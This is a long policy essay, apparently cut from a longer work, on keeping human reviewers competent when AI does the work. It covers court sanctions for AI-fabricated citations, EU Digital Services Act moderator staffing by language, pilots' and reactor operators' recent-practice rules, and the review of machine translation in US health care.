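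People who represent themselves account for 885 of the American entries in Charlotin's database, about 59 per cent. Rule 11 also requires them to certify that their arguments have a basis in law, though they have no legal training and often can't afford a legal research database. *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, a page by the law firm DK Law, reports that Marc Treadwell, a federal judge in Georgia, also makes self-represented plaintiffs disclose AI use and confirm that their filings are accurate. It cites a Bloomberg Law count showing that courts had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants since mid-2023.

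A tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer can look up whether each case she cites exists, and the court could give her a free website and a one-page guide for doing so. She usually can't judge whether a real case applies to her lease. Prohibiting AI would take away a source of help without giving her a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* cites World Justice Project figures that rank the United States 112th of 143 countries for access to and affordability of civil justice. It also reports that some plaintiffs and small firms have won cases with AI's help. It would be fairer to strictly require litigants without lawyers to check that cases exist, but to be lenient when they misread a real one. That would leave more of the expert checking to judges and their clerks, who are already busy.

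### Junior lawyers and training in verification

Much of the legal work that AI now does used to train junior lawyers. A junior who checked the citations in a partner's brief had to open every case, and in the process learned how courts reason and how advocates exaggerate. If software confirms the citations, the firm saves the hours she would have spent, but she reads fewer cases. The question of whether checking AI's work can replace that training extends beyond law, and the legal profession cannot answer it alone.

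Firms have shown little sign so far of ending junior hiring. The National Association for Law Placement reported that about 93 per cent of 2024 law graduates had jobs ten months after graduating, a record. But that figure is a poor guide to the effect of AI. Large American firms choose many of their recruits about two years before the recruits start work, so they selected many of those graduates before ChatGPT existed. The figure also doesn't measure how much research graduates do in their jobs.

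Schwartz had practised for three decades and the three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* were senior, so the sanctions cases do not suggest that inexperience is the main cause. But *Ayinde* shows that a firm or chambers can contribute to such errors by neglecting a junior. The judges described the barrister as extremely junior and apparently working beyond her competence. They raised questions about those who had trained and supervised her, approved the end of her training and given her the work. Referring her to a regulator could lead to a penalty for the error, but it would not give her the supervision she had lacked.

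Law schools and bars have started to respond, mostly with courses. Case Western Reserve University in Ohio announced in 2025 that it would require all first-year law students to earn a certificate in legal AI. Pfefferkorn wants every state bar to require continuing education about AI research tools, as many do for substance abuse and bias. Such a course could persuade lawyers to check AI output, which would have prevented many of the cases in the database, but it would be less helpful to a lawyer who opens the right case and does not understand it.

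The NextGen bar exam, which the first US states scheduled for July 2026, covers legal research as a separate skill. Its designers began work before chatbots spread, but the exam is closer to what courts now need than another hour of lectures. Under present rules, a lawyer who cannot tell whether the cases in a brief support its argument is still qualified to sign it. A bar could go further and test for this by giving candidates an AI-written brief in which every case is real but three do not support the argument.

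## Content moderators and languages under the Digital Services Act

Social media companies make too many moderation decisions for anyone to question each one. In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed or restricted content or accounts in the EU about 42 million times a month on its own initiative, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. Software made most of these decisions alone.

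The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, lets platforms automate content moderation. Two of its provisions deal with the people who check the software. Article 20(6) covers who decides users' complaints, and Article 42(2) requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language.

Suppose a Danish woman posts a TikTok video in which she repeats a slur that a stranger shouted at her and condemns it. TikTok's software removes the video, and she complains. A Danish speaker would understand within seconds that she is quoting someone. A reviewer who relies on a rough machine translation might notice only the slur and confirm the removal.

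### Who decides a complaint

Online platforms, except small ones, must let users contest moderation decisions through an internal complaints system. Article 20(6) requires them to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. The Act does not define "appropriately qualified" or require staff to understand the language of the post. Someone who cannot understand a post is hardly qualified to judge it, but a platform could argue that translation software is enough.

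The word "supervision" is also open to interpretation. Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, reads it as allowing people to play a high-level role without examining every complaint. TikTok could then let software reject the woman's complaint while a manager monitored the system's results and could turn it off, but didn't approve each decision. Recital 58 of the Act supports a stricter reading, since it calls for complaint systems to be "subject to human review where automated means are used". But a recital only helps to interpret an article, and a platform could claim that checking a sample counts as human review.

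*Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* (Enarsson, 2025) concludes that EU rules effectively require a mix of automation and human oversight. The platforms' reports do not show how much of each they use to handle complaints. The median complaint took about 12 minutes to decide at Instagram and more than four days at X. Instagram's speed suggests that software decides many of its complaints, although a well-staffed team could be that fast.

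### A duty to publish numbers

Article 42(2) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months on their moderation staff for each official language, including those who handle complaints and reports of illegal content. The platforms must also describe the staff's qualifications, linguistic expertise, training and support.

The article sets no minimum number of moderators for each language. A platform that correctly reports zero Danish-speaking moderators has met this duty, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and X all reported zero for the second half of 2025. None of the eight social media platforms in the Danish study covered all 24 official EU languages. A minimum would be hard to set, because a professional network and a video app with the same number of Danish users may need very different amounts of Danish moderation.

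Platforms have had to use standard templates for their transparency reports since July 2025, and they published the first reports in this format in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Platforms may now count a moderator under a language only if their proficiency is at least B2, the fourth of six levels on the common European scale. This standard is more precise than the AI Act's "necessary competence", but it covers only language. A B2 speaker can follow most news reports but may miss the irony or slang that determines whether a post is hateful.

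Descriptions of training are harder to check. X, for example, states that each reviewer goes through "extensive training and refreshers", which an outsider cannot compare with another platform's training. A policy brief from the College of Europe points out that the language breakdown mainly follows the official languages of member states and leaves out others that many people in the EU use, so a platform need not disclose how many of its moderators read Arabic, for instance.

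### Moderators for four languages

The table uses the Danish study's figures from the first harmonised reports, which cover July to December 2025. Platforms published another round of reports in August 2026.

| Platform | German | Dutch | Danish | Estonian | Monthly users in Denmark | Danish-speaking moderators per million of those users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 659* | 131* | 25* | 3* | 4.4 million | 5.6 |
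| Instagram | 659* | 131* | 25* | 3* | 4.0 million | 6.3 |
| TikTok | 366 | 55 | 11 | 4 | 1.5 million | 7.3 |
| Snapchat | 89 | 57 | 56 | 0 | 2.7 million | 20.7 |
| X | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 million | 0 |

*Facebook and Instagram share these moderators.

Snapchat appears to do best for Danish users, but platforms may count a multilingual moderator once under each language. Snapchat's language figures add up to 1,939, but its total staff is 1,430. Some of its 56 Danish speakers may therefore also be among its 55 Swedish speakers. In the same data, X is listed with 1,088 English-speaking moderators but only 1,059 moderators in total, so at least one figure must be wrong or count something different.

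TikTok's language counts, by contrast, add up to 3,202, which is 472 short of its total of 3,674. The other 472 may be moderators without an assigned language, a group that TikTok was already expanding in 2024, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). Such moderators can recognise nudity or a dangerous stunt without knowing the language, so a count of Danish speakers understates the staff available to review Danish users' videos.

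Few platforms report whether their moderators work full time, and several use outside contractors. Some moderators also serve people outside Europe. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported 2,961 Spanish speakers, more than four times its number of German speakers. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) found that moderators based outside the EU can also cover English, Spanish and Portuguese, so many of the 2,961 may mainly review posts from Latin America.

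User numbers can be unreliable too. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. YouTube counts accounts, and one person may have several.

### Complaints per Danish-speaking moderator

Platforms do not have to report complaints by country or language, so the number of complaints per Danish-speaking moderator can only be estimated. TikTok received about 2.51 million complaints a month from 178.3 million EU users, or 14,093 per million users. If Danes complain at the same rate, TikTok's 1.5 million Danish users send about 21,100 complaints a month. That is 1,920 for each of the 11 Danish-speaking moderators, compared with 684 for each TikTok moderator across the EU.

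If a careful decision takes five minutes and a full-time moderator works 140 hours a month, Danish complaints would take 160 hours a month per Danish-speaking moderator, compared with an EU average of 57 hours per moderator. TikTok as a whole could have a person examine every complaint and still have staff time for other work, but its Danish-speaking moderators could not get through all the complaints from Denmark even if they did nothing else.

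The calculation shows that a platform can have enough staff overall and still have too few for one language. It doesn't establish that TikTok handles Danish complaints badly, because Danes may complain less than other Europeans, many of their videos may contain no Danish, and some complaints may take only ten seconds to review. The 11 moderators may also work on something other than complaints.

Counting decisions instead would not solve the problem, because platforms don't have to include the language of the content when they report each decision to the EU's public Transparency Database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that only about half of the records included the language, and that all of these came from Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com.

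The database also does not reliably show whether a person took part in a decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

### Moderation quality in smaller languages

Automated moderation tends to work worse outside English because developers have less training data for most other languages. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reviews this research and discusses Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections to posts. A note appears only after people with differing views have rated it helpful. A small language such as Greek may have too few raters, even if their views are as varied as those of English speakers. Volunteers may therefore be unable to replace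 moderators in the languages where platforms employ the fewest.

A widely spoken language can still be short of moderators if its users write far more posts than the moderators can read. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated the share of hateful posts that Twitter's moderators could have reviewed at its reported 2023 staffing, assuming that three people review each post and that each moderator reviews 100 posts an hour. The share ranged from about 1 per cent in Spanish to 25 per cent in German. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* similarly found far fewer moderators per unit of content for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic than for English. It also found that smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language.

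These studies measure staffing, which is only indirect evidence of quality. Experts in a Danish study tested quality more directly by finding illegal hate speech and reporting it to Facebook, X and TikTok between January 2023 and June 2024. The platforms removed 247 of 1,130 posts and comments, or 22 per cent. Low removal could result from weak language skills, slow procedures or disagreement about the law. Comparing removal rates for the same kinds of posts in a widely spoken language and a small one would help to distinguish these causes.

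### The error rates that platforms publish

Platforms must publish three measures of how well their automated moderation works, broken down by official language. Accuracy is the share of all the system's judgements that are right. Precision is the share of the posts it acts on that really break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches. These are some of the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected for the second half of 2025:

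| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy looks perfect because most posts are harmless. If 1,000 out of a million posts broke the rules, a system with Facebook's recall and precision would miss 480 violations and wrongly act on about 22 harmless posts, but it would still be right 99.95 per cent of the time. YouTube's recall is so low that it more likely reflects an unusual way of counting than a system that misses almost everything.

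The language breakdown, which would be the most useful part for Danish or Estonian users, is mostly missing. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, Pinterest covered none, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Country figures are a poor substitute because a Turkish post from Berlin would count towards Germany's figure. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content. According to Checkstep, which sells moderation software, the official instructions also exclude image-only violations from the language figures.

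Measuring recall in a small language also takes competent readers, who have to find the violations among posts the software passed. If one Estonian post in 1,000 breaks the rules, finding 100 violations in a random sample means reading about 100,000 posts. At 100 posts an hour, that takes 1,000 hours, and Meta has three Estonian speakers, who also have to answer complaints. Meta could instead test the software on posts already known to break the rules, but such a set might leave out new slang.

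### The cuts at TikTok and Meta

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024. By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, a fall of 41 per cent, while its monthly users there had grown to 189 million, according to Social Media Today, a trade news site. In those six months TikTok removed roughly 104 million uploads, 94.1 per cent of them by software without human review. The number of Danish-speaking moderators fell from 27 in 2023 to 11 in 2025, though the new B2 rule may explain part of that drop.

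Further job losses followed in 2026. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, while TikTok and Meta turned to AI and moved some work elsewhere. Meta announced more advanced AI moderation in March. Its employees later told the Guardian that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff and had become "skeleton teams" (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). The 2025 moderator counts do not reflect these cuts.

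The companies argue that software now does the job better. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Another argument for automation is that many moderators are harmed by spending their working days looking at abuse and violence. Heer quotes a commentator who finds it inconsistent to condemn that harm and then object when AI takes over the work.

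Meta's employees reply that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Users then find it harder to reach anyone who can correct the mistake. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok moderators who lost their jobs are fighting the cuts. It describes moderators as the platform's front line and warns that a safeguard is being weakened. The workers want to keep their jobs, but they are also among the few people who see how the systems fail.

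Both sides could be right, because Meta's figure is an average. Suppose 95 per cent of decisions are in widely spoken languages, where the AI makes 15 per cent fewer mistakes than people, and 5 per cent are in less widely spoken ones, where it makes 25 per cent more. If people make mistakes equally often in both groups, the AI still makes 13 per cent fewer overall. Meta would have to publish the comparison for each language to answer its employees' objection.

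The cuts may also affect the software later. Moderators' decisions often serve as training data, so a platform that dismisses most of its Danish-speaking moderators loses some of the examples its AI could use to learn Danish. The platform can buy labelled examples from contractors, but the contractors would also have to know the language and the rules.

### What the Commission has acted on

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, and it has come closest to addressing staffing in its dealings with X. In May 2024 it asked X for information about having cut its moderation team by almost 20 per cent and reduced the number of EU languages the team covered. Such a request is not a finding that a platform broke the law. The Commission later decided that X had breached the Act, but the action plan it accepted in July 2026 was about transparency and researchers' access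 to data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

In its most relevant case on complaints, the Commission made a preliminary finding in October 2025 that Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not give users proper ways to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission objected, among other things, that users apparently could not explain their appeals or add evidence. Under such a system, the Danish woman could not have told the reviewer that she was quoting a stranger. But this objection is about the complaint form, which Meta could fix without hiring anyone.

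In 2026 the Commission also opened an investigation into Snapchat. Regulators suspect that its moderation does not effectively stop information that leads users to drugs, vapes and other restricted goods, according to the business news site PYMNTS. None of these actions has established how many moderators a language needs or what makes the staff who supervise complaints "appropriately qualified".

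The Act's rules on systemic risk could support a stronger case. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the College of Europe brief notes that they must consider how linguistic differences affect harm and enforcement. The Commission could argue that a platform with hardly any moderators who speak Estonian has not reduced the risk of illegal content in Estonian. The platform would answer that its software handles Estonian well. The Commission would then need the software's error rates for Estonian, and most platforms have not published error rates by language.

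Outside auditors must also examine the largest platforms every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says the 2026 audit reports and risk assessments were coming out as the year ended. An auditor could ask for a sample of rejected Danish complaints and have an independent Danish speaker decide them again. This would be better evidence of competence than a staff count, and it would cost little for one language. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission met platforms and national regulators to discuss the transparency reports and the database, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

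### Why platforms lack moderators for small languages

X has about 728,000 users in Denmark and no moderator who speaks Danish. Most of those users presumably speak Danish, so the cause is not a lack of Danish speakers. A platform can hire a fluent speaker and teach that person its rules much faster than a hospital can find another breast radiologist, since the hospital may have to wait years for someone to finish training. The platform's shortage therefore depends mainly on how much it decides to spend on moderators.

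Moderating small languages costs more per user. Keeping one moderator on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people working 35 hours each, whether the language has half a million speakers or 90 million. TikTok's four Estonian speakers could not quite provide that cover, and Meta's single Maltese speaker could provide about a fifth of it. Platforms that move work to countries with lower wages can find Spanish speakers in Latin America, but they will find few Estonian speakers outside Estonia. If nobody is on duty overnight, a delay until morning may be acceptable for most posts, but it may not be for a live threat of violence.

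Some of the knowledge moderators need is scarce. To judge whether a post is illegal hate speech, a moderator may need to know national case law and the current slang of local extremist groups, and a small country may have few people who know both. The DSA gives platforms access to some of these people. National authorities can name organisations with proven expertise as "trusted flaggers", whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. By August 2026 there were 83 trusted flaggers across the EU.

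A platform with access to experts may not act on their advice. In an average month in the second half of 2025, trusted flaggers reported 5,255 items to Facebook, which took 182 moderation actions in response. TikTok took 20 actions on 32 items. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati warns that platforms may count items and actions differently, and some reports may have been unfounded.

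## Recent-practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

US regulators require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to have done their work recently and to pass regular tests, because their skills can fade without practice. A pilot who leaves the flying to the autopilot for a year may no longer fly as well by hand, whereas a content moderator who speaks Danish will not lose the language after a year of approving software's decisions. The law also requires recent practice for physicians who read mammograms. Pilots and reactor operators spend much of their time watching automation that they may suddenly have to correct or take over from.

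### Recent work, tests and a way back

The Code of Federal Regulations contains the pilot rule in *Pilot qualification* and the rules for reactor operators in *Licenses*.

| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter |
| Measured performance | Proficiency checks under separate training rules | An annual operating test and a written examination |
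| Route back after falling short | Three take-offs and landings with a check pilot, who assesses other pilots | 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator's direction |

The practice minimums require recent work but do not test how well the person does it. They also require very different amounts of practice. If a pilot flies by hand for five minutes around each of the three required take-offs and three required landings, that adds up to half an hour in 90 days. A reactor operator must work 56 or 60 hours a quarter, but may spend much of that time watching a plant run normally.

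The tests cover situations that do not arise on an ordinary shift. Reactor operators follow a training programme that lasts up to two years and then starts again. The regulation lists 27 operations and failures to practise. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the others every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system. They can practise on a simulator, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a programme with a different design.

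Pilots and reactor operators whose recent practice has lapsed cannot simply resume work. A returning pilot must handle a simulated failure of the most critical engine on take-off and land on instruments at the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient or requires more manoeuvres first. This check is harder than the three ordinary landings that would have kept the pilot current. A returning reactor operator must tour the whole plant and take part in shift handovers to learn what has changed.

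Simulators also prevent a problem that a small mammography service can have, where nobody is left to supervise the person returning to practice. Relief pilots on international flights, who get few landings, routinely requalify in simulators. Many domestic pilots did the same during the pandemic, according to FLYING Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*. The pilot rule has no exception for a shortage of pilots. The regulator may vary the required numbers for closely related aircraft, but only if the airline shows that doing so is equally safe.

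### Who pays for the practice

These rules put most of the cost on employers. An airline may not use a pilot who lacks the three landings, so it has a strong reason to provide simulator time and a check pilot. A nuclear plant must run the training programme, keep the examination papers and certify its own operators. The NRC may ask to see the tests or give them itself, which is a useful check on an employer that tests its own staff. Pilots and operators share the risk, because they can't work while they don't meet the requirements.

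People who already work shifts or land aircraft as part of their job meet the minimum without spending extra time, but those who have moved to other work have to set aside many hours for it. A plant engineer who wants to keep an active licence, for example, has to spend 224 to 240 hours a year in the control room, about an eighth of a full-time job.

Employers might not pay for routine practice voluntarily. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker. With their most informative checker, the organisation catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, so it stops paying for routine practice. When the checker first fails, the organisation's staff catch only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75.0 per cent at an organisation with a less informative checker. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions. In the model, the organisation foresees the loss of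 skill and accepts it because that is cheaper than paying for practice.

### Which skills pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. During the descent, they strayed more than 10 knots from 8 per cent of their assigned speeds with the autopilot on, and from 15 per cent without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. The difference could be due to chance. They struggled more when they had to break off a landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

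They did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. The researchers took away the flight computer, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts, which none had practised recently. Only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing.

The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings for these failures. This part of the study is closest to AI review, because a wrong loan recommendation doesn't come with an alarm either. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, all but one pilot slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least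 four times.

Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. They also found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The study tested each pilot only once, so it compares skills with one another and does not measure how much any skill had declined.

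A larger study, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), found that hand-flying also suffers without recent practice. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours, hours in the aircraft type or time since flight school.

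The two studies can be reconciled because they measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the average distance from the path. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within the limits Casner and colleagues used. But Haslbeck and Hoermann did not assign pilots to long-haul flying, so other features of long-haul work may explain part of the gap in precision.

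These findings support requiring recent practice rather than relying on a licence or a long career as evidence of skill. They also show a weakness in the pilot rule, which requires three take-offs and landings. These mainly exercise manual flying skills, and a pilot can complete them without diagnosing a failed instrument.

### The FAA's advice and the missing count

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. That November the FAA adopted a binding rule that required more manual manoeuvres in training, but gave airlines until 2019 to add them.

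The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General then examined whether pilots were getting the practice. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no method for determining how often airline pilots flew manually. FAA officials estimated that planes flew on automation 90 per cent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to avoid mistakes that would count against them.

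Asking pilots how often they flew by hand would not have solved the problem. The auditors cited a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On basic manoeuvres without automation, the pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5, depending on the manoeuvre, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required.

The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots got enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 training rule, but did not explain how it knew the rule would be enough.

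The FAA's later *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. But it advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not binding either, repeats this advice. It also warns that pilots know many of the hand-flown test exercises so well that the results may not show their true skill, and recommends adding unexpected ones.

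The FAA has a reasonable case against quotas for manual flying. A pilot could meet a ten-hour quota by holding a steady course in calm air and learn little, or feel pressed to fly by hand in bad weather at the end of the month. But an airline can record hours of manual flying without setting a quota, and without that record neither the airline nor the FAA can tell whether encouraging manual flying works.

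Recording flights can also discourage practice. The trade publication Halldale reports in *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that a small deviation will set off an alert in the airline's data monitoring. It also reports that 30 per cent of pilots at one large airline made excessive rudder movements after switching off the autopilot on approach. EASA, the European regulator, found that some airlines required full automation whenever possible, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off.

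Automation may soon weaken the only recent-practice number the FAA enforces, the requirement for three take-offs and landings. The rule for airline pilots does not specify that they must make these by hand. But for passenger flights by commuter and charter operators, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications* requires the captain to have made them as the "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

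Until now this gap has mattered little for take-offs, because airline pilots make them by hand. But in October 2026 the FAA proposed conditions for certifying an automated take-off system on the Embraer E195-E2, a jet with up to 146 seats. According to *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026), the system lifts the nose and controls the first part of the climb without the pilot's input. Unless the FAA rewords the recent-practice rule, a pilot could arguably count such a take-off towards the three that the rule requires.

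### What a loan officer or a lawyer lacks

Recent-practice rules are easier to run in aviation and nuclear power, which have few employers, licensed staff, good simulators and well-defined failures, than they would be for the loan officer who reviews the software's refusal of the self-employed carpenter or the lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief.

An inspector can realistically visit 81 airlines. There are more banks, but supervisors already examine their records. Many lawyers work alone, with no training department and no colleague to act as check pilot. Having a small number of employers makes measurement possible but does not ensure that anyone does it. The FAA had only a few dozen airlines to oversee and still did not know how often their pilots flew by hand.

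A regulator can enforce a recent-practice rule by suspending the person's licence. A reactor operator's licence is valid for one plant, and a pilot's landings count for one type of aircraft, so both rules test roughly the work the person will do, unlike a lawyer's general licence. Many loan officers have no personal licence, but this is the easiest gap to close because the law can put the duty on the bank. The pilot rule already binds both the airline and the pilot.

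A bank can test a loan officer with old applications and a screen, without anything as elaborate as a flight simulator. Marking the answers is harder. An examiner can measure whether a pilot is 300 feet too low, but a bank rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Experienced colleagues can agree about the carpenter's flood repairs, but they may disagree about a weaker business. A test with misused cases planted in a legal brief would have the same limit, because many arguments about precedent have no agreed answer.

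The list of failures that reactor operators practise may be the hardest part of their rules to copy for AI review. Engineers know most of the ways a pump or a control rod can fail, and a plant's design changes slowly. Lending software can start making a new kind of mistake after an update, and no one may notice for months. It would still be worth having reviewers practise catching known errors, but that may not prepare them for new ones. The pilots who had rehearsed instrument failures did no better when they faced new failures.

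Practice also adds little time to a pilot's work, because a plane flown by hand arrives at about the same time as one on autopilot. A loan officer who assesses an application without the software may spend half an hour on work that the software does in seconds. At the reactor operator's minimum of 56 hours a quarter, she would assess 112 applications this way. The bank would pay for those hours and might see no benefit until the software failed.

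## Whether required review trains experts or leaves only checking jobs

Pilots and reactor operators practise to keep a skill they already have, but a profession also needs newcomers. Most newcomers have learned by doing routine work under supervision, such as drafting contracts or translating leaflets, and AI now does much of that work. Requiring review keeps a human in the process, but that person may end up in a checking-only job, reviewing machine output and doing little or none of the work that teaches people to review.

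Translation is a useful test case because free machine translation has been available on phones since about 2010, and a US health-care rule explicitly requires a qualified human to review some machine translations.

### How one mandate could have opposite effects

Suppose a surgeon writes in a patient's instructions, "Hold your blood thinner for five days before the operation." Clinicians use "hold" to mean "stop taking", but the software translates it into Spanish as "mantenga", which means "keep taking". The Spanish reads well, and a patient who follows it could bleed dangerously during surgery. To catch the error, a reviewer must know both Spanish and how American surgeons write.

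On the optimistic hypothesis, the mandate guarantees that somebody will pay for this knowledge. A hospital needs a translator however good the software gets, whereas without the mandate it could decide that the software was good enough and dismiss its translators. Students would then risk spending four years training for work that a product improving every year could take over. If too few people qualify under the mandate, pay rises and more students enrol. Employers also start training their own staff, because they can't lawfully send out critical translations without a reviewer. In a partial precedent, England's breast screening programme needed two readers for every mammogram and found many of them by training radiographers.

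On the pessimistic hypothesis, the law keeps the job of approving translations but not the practice that prepares people to do it. The hospital still needs someone to approve the Spanish instructions, but it no longer needs a junior to draft them. Today's reviewers learned by translating thousands of documents. They can check the software's output until they retire, so until then the hospital can comply with the law and has no reason to train anyone. Their successors will have read machine translations all their working lives and may not notice "mantenga". Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) likewise argues that, across the whole economy, the gains from AI come mainly from experts who formed their judgement before it existed, while firms hire fewer of the juniors who would replace them.

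Which hypothesis is right for a given profession depends largely on four conditions.

| Condition | Favours new experts | Favours checking-only jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Reviewers must prove they can do the work unaided | The employer decides who is qualified |
| Learning from review | Finding and explaining errors builds skill | Reviewers mostly approve fluent text |
| Cost of training | Someone other than the individual employer pays | Each employer hopes another will train |
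| Reviewers needed | Output grows as fast as review speeds up | One senior replaces several juniors |

### Machine translation in US health care

Federal regulations require health-care organisations to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. Under 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*), a qualified human translator must review machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A surgeon's instructions arguably meet all three conditions, and a cafeteria menu probably meets none.

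Demand for reviewers could be large. The regulation covers virtually every organisation in the US health-care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2024). KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) reports that about 28.5 million people aged five and over had limited English in 2024.

The government's online text of 20 July 2026 still contained the translation rule. A federal court struck down other parts of the same regulation in October 2025, and the health department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, those parts extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) also describes the ruling as limited to specific provisions.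 A new rule under Title VI, an older civil rights law, may matter more for enforcement. According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), it stops the department from finding discrimination based on unequal effects alone. It is unclear whether this will affect how the department enforces the translation rule.

Under eCFR's *Definitions*, the regulation requires a "qualified translator" to have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding English and another language. The translator must also be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary the text needs, and follow accepted ethical principles such as confidentiality. The definition does not require a licence, exam, minimum hours or recent work, and it does not specify to whom proficiency must be demonstrated. A hospital could commission a serious test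 or accept a bilingual employee's assurance. By contrast, Washington State DSHS's *How do you define a certified translator?* requires translators to pass a written translation exam and complete training in professional ethics.

The definition supports the optimistic hypothesis in one respect, because it requires a person to be able to translate even if the job is only to review. Someone who has corrected machine output for years but can't produce a sound translation alone should not qualify. But this protects patients only if the hospital identifies such a reviewer, and the rule does not require it to test anyone.

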